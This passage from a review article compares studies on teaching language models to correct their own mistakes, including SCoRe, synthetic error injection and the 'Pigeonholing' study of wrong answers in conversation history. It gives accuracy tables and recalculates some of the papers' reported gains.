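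|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Supervised, on paired answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 61.8% | 59.4% | – | – |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | – | – |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Kumar and colleagues report a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. The last two columns show that 14.4 of those points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers, so on this test the model mostly learned when not to revise. On programming problems, however, where they trained Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of problems corrected on the second attempt rose from 7.9 to 15.2 percent.

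### Inserted errors and supervised training

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can learn to correct themselves through a method that needs less and has worked for self-driving cars. Engineers randomly shift the camera image during training, as if the car had drifted, and teach the car to steer back.

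The language version used two tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving four-by-four Sudoku puzzles step by step. Three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters each learned from worked solutions. One version of the training data contained only correct solutions, while in the other a fifth of the solutions contained one to four inserted errors. For example, a solution might include the false sum 9,872 + 86,380 = 106,252, followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct sum, 96,252. The penalty excluded the wrong steps, so the models learned to react to errors without learning to make them.

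Accuracy rose by less than 5 points in multiplication. In Sudoku, it rose by roughly 10 points for the Qwen and Llama models but not at all for Gemma. To see why the gains were so small, the researchers cut solutions off just after an error and let the trained models continue. Some of the errors came from the software that had made the training data, and others were made by the same base model after training only on correct solutions.

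| Model and task | Inserted errors noticed | Genuine errors noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Noticing a mistake often did not lead to correcting it. In multiplication, Qwen corrected 99 percent of inserted errors but only 40 percent of genuine ones. According to the paper, a model that announced a mistake and then failed to fix it had almost always written the same wrong step again. The paper's own figures suggest a lower rate. Qwen noticed an error without correcting it in 38 percent of all cases. It repeated the error in 25 percent of the cases it failed to correct, or about 15 percent of all cases, so at most about two in five of the errors it noticed but didn't correct were repeats.

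The inserted errors were realistic. For each of 100 genuine multiplication errors, the researchers drew 10,000 inserted ones, and they found an exact match at least 95 percent of the time for every model. The models also missed most bad Sudoku moves, which are easy to check, so the difficulty of checking doesn't explain the failure. Wu and colleagues attribute it to distribution shift, because the models learned to correct errors where the software inserted them, but their own errors occur in other contexts.

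The software inserted errors at random steps, most of which the model could have done correctly. A wrong sum at such a step differs from the model's own calculation, so it is easy to spot. The model's own errors occur where its calculation is wrong. If it calculates 9,872 + 86,380 as 106,252, the written sum matches its calculation and the error is hard to spot. Even if it does announce a mistake and recalculates, it is likely to get 106,252 again. Sampling at higher temperatures made little difference to how many errors the models corrected.

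### Wrong answers in earlier turns

*Pigeonholing* studies a simpler kind of inserted error, a complete wrong answer earlier in the conversation. The wrong answer appeared either in the user's message, as a suggestion, or in the assistant's earlier replies to the same question, and no one in the conversation pointed out that it was wrong. The study tested ten models. Three were proprietary (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and have since been superseded. The mathematics test had 43 geometry problems, with 50 attempts at each.

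| Model | No error | Wrong answer in two assistant turns | Wrong answer suggested once by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 41.3% |

The paper's main figures are drops of 38 percent in mathematics and 40 percent in coding. The mathematics figure is relative, averaging each model's loss as a share of its starting score. In percentage points, the average mathematics loss is 20 for assistant errors and 22 for user errors, but losses vary widely between models, and Sonnet lost only 5 points to errors in its own turns. The coding figure combines losses of 36 percent from assistant errors and 45 percent from user errors. These are probably also relative, and they were measured on problems that each model had already failed once.

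Gemini lost 27 points even though it could use up to 2,048 tokens to reason before answering. By contrast, the thinking models that kept running sums still added correctly after a history of wrong totals.

Repeating a wrong answer made its effect worse. Three small open models answered six sets of multiple-choice questions, with a randomly chosen wrong option inserted up to five times.

| Model | No error | One assistant error | Three | Five | One user error |
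|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.0% | 48.1% | 41.4% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.2% | 24.2% | 18.8% | 15.7% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1% | 58.8% | 52.3% | 49.3% | 50.0% |

For all three, a single suggestion from the user did more harm than a single wrong answer in the assistant's turn. On questions of opinion, however, the proprietary models were affected more by their own earlier turns. They reversed their usual view in 28 percent of responses when the opposite view appeared in their own turns, and in 18 percent when it appeared in the user's. But it appeared in two of their own turns and only one of the user's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who expressed it.

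The paper also concludes that being good at a problem does little to protect a model from the error, citing a weak correlation between accuracy with and without the error. The correlation was weak for GPT-4.1 and some of the small models, but it was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.52 for Sonnet.

Earlier text narrows the range of a model's answers even when that text contains no errors. On open-ended questions from one collection, Gemini gave about 49 different responses in 50 attempts. When one of its own responses already appeared five times in the history, it gave about 8.

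### Training with wrong answers in the history

The researchers then trained the three small models by reinforcement learning, with wrong answers inserted into the training prompts. The models wrote their own replies and got a reward for correct ones. For comparison, the researchers gave the same models the same training without the inserted errors. They used two training sets, one of science questions and one of questions about people's beliefs and motives. Each had two further test sets that the models had not trained on.

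| Average accuracy over all models and test sets | Untrained | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With inserted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three assistant errors in the history | 37.5% | 40.9% | 56.4% |
| One user error | 33.1% | 32.6% | 52.2% |

The paper reports relative gains over ordinary reinforcement learning of 43 percent for assistant errors and 60 percent for user errors. In percentage points, the gains are about 16 and 20. Recalculating the relative gains from the published scores gives the same 60 percent for user errors, but 38 percent for assistant errors.

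Results varied widely around these averages. With assistant errors in the history, Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three models, gained about 18 points on the social questions but nothing on the scientific ones. On the hardest science questions, its accuracy was 40.9 percent without errors, 17.2 percent with three errors before training, and 17.7 percent with three errors after training. Part of the gain for user errors comes from an odd result in the comparison group, where ordinary training cut Qwen2.5-3B's score on the basic science questions from 71.6 to 14.4 percent when the user suggested a wrong answer.

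In a separate test, the models answered each question three times in a row, reading their own earlier answers, with no errors inserted. On the third attempt, the models trained with errors scored only about 2 points higher on average than those with ordinary training. Most of that came from an 8-point gain by Gemma on one test set. The other five comparisons showed gains of 2 points or less. Even untrained models scored higher with each attempt, which would happen automatically if a question counts as solved once any attempt is right.

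### Whose mistakes the training uses

Training on inserted errors seems to have failed with supervised learning but worked with reinforcement learning. Separating the results by the kind of mistake in the test resolves much of this contradiction. Kumar and colleagues' programming experiment belongs in this comparison because it tested repairs to both the model's own programs and another model's.

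| Study | Mistakes in training | Training | Test on inserted mistakes or another model's | Test on the model's own mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (Qwen, multiplication) | Inserted | Supervised | 99% corrected | 40% corrected |
| *Pigeonholing* | Inserted | Reinforcement learning | 16 points above ordinary training | 2 points above ordinary training |
| Kumar and colleagues, paired answers | The original model's | Supervised | 59.8% repaired | Second attempt 1.8 points worse than the first |
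| Kumar and colleagues, SCoRe | The model's own | Reinforcement learning | 60.6% repaired | Second attempt 12.2 points better than the first |

Supervised training was enough to teach models to correct inserted errors. In *Pigeonholing*, training on pairs of better and worse answers, without reinforcement learning, also raised accuracy by about 10 to 12 points. Letting the model write its own continuation during reinforcement learning did not help much with its own errors, and the only large gain on those came from training on them.

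A model that understands a question can handle an inserted answer by ignoring it and answering afresh. But if a model got the question wrong unaided, a fresh answer will often be wrong too. *Pigeonholing* similarly distinguishes keeping an ability that a bad history would suppress from gaining a new one.

Factors other than the choice of mistakes probably matter too. When Kumar and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning in SCoRe's second stage with supervised training on the model's successful corrections, the gain on the second mathematics attempt fell from 4.4 to 2.2 points. The tasks also differ, since rejecting one option out of four is easier than redoing a faulty calculation. An experiment could measure how much each factor contributes by training Wu and colleagues' models on multiplication with inserted and genuine errors, using both supervised and reinforcement learning for each.

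### Why heavily trained models still follow bad histories

In theory, a model that trains long enough on its own actions and their results learns what those actions cause. Developers train current models extensively in this way, but wrong answers in the history still mislead many of these models.

Part of the explanation is that most of the tests use planted text, which the theory's guarantees don't cover. If a model's earlier answers are right nine times in ten during training, relying on them earns reward. The model learns to do so, and then tends to rely on planted wrong answers too.

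Training may also fail to reward recovery from mistakes. Kumar and colleagues trained one model on single answers, with no credit for revising, and its second attempts scored 2.4 points lower than its first. The untrained model dropped 11.2 points, so even this training prevented most of the drop. Reasoning models get more practice at recovery, because a reward for the final answer also rewards withdrawing a wrong step on the way to it. But they practice within one chain of thought, and the skill may not carry over to correcting a wrong answer from an earlier turn.

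There is better evidence for a shortage of faulty histories in training. In *Pigeonholing*, ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy after assistant errors by 3 points but didn't help with user errors, while adding errors to the same training helped with both. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), many models corrected a mistake in someone else's text but missed the identical mistake in their own. The paper links this to post-training data, which it found has few examples of writers catching their own errors.

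Models may already be able to correct their own mistakes and need only a small prompt to do so. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites an average failure rate of 64.5 percent on this comparison across 14 open models, and reports that adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced it by 89.3 percent. If that reduction is relative, the failure rate fell to about 7 percent.

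Finally, training stops long before the limit that the theory describes, and good models make few of the mistakes they would need to learn from. A model that solves 98 percent of its training problems produces only one failed attempt in 50. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* addresses this by starting reinforcement learning partway through failed solutions. The recovery test used 131 mathematics questions that every model in the comparison sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Each model had to continue from the first 10 to 90 percent of one of its own wrong solutions. The training made recovery more likely.
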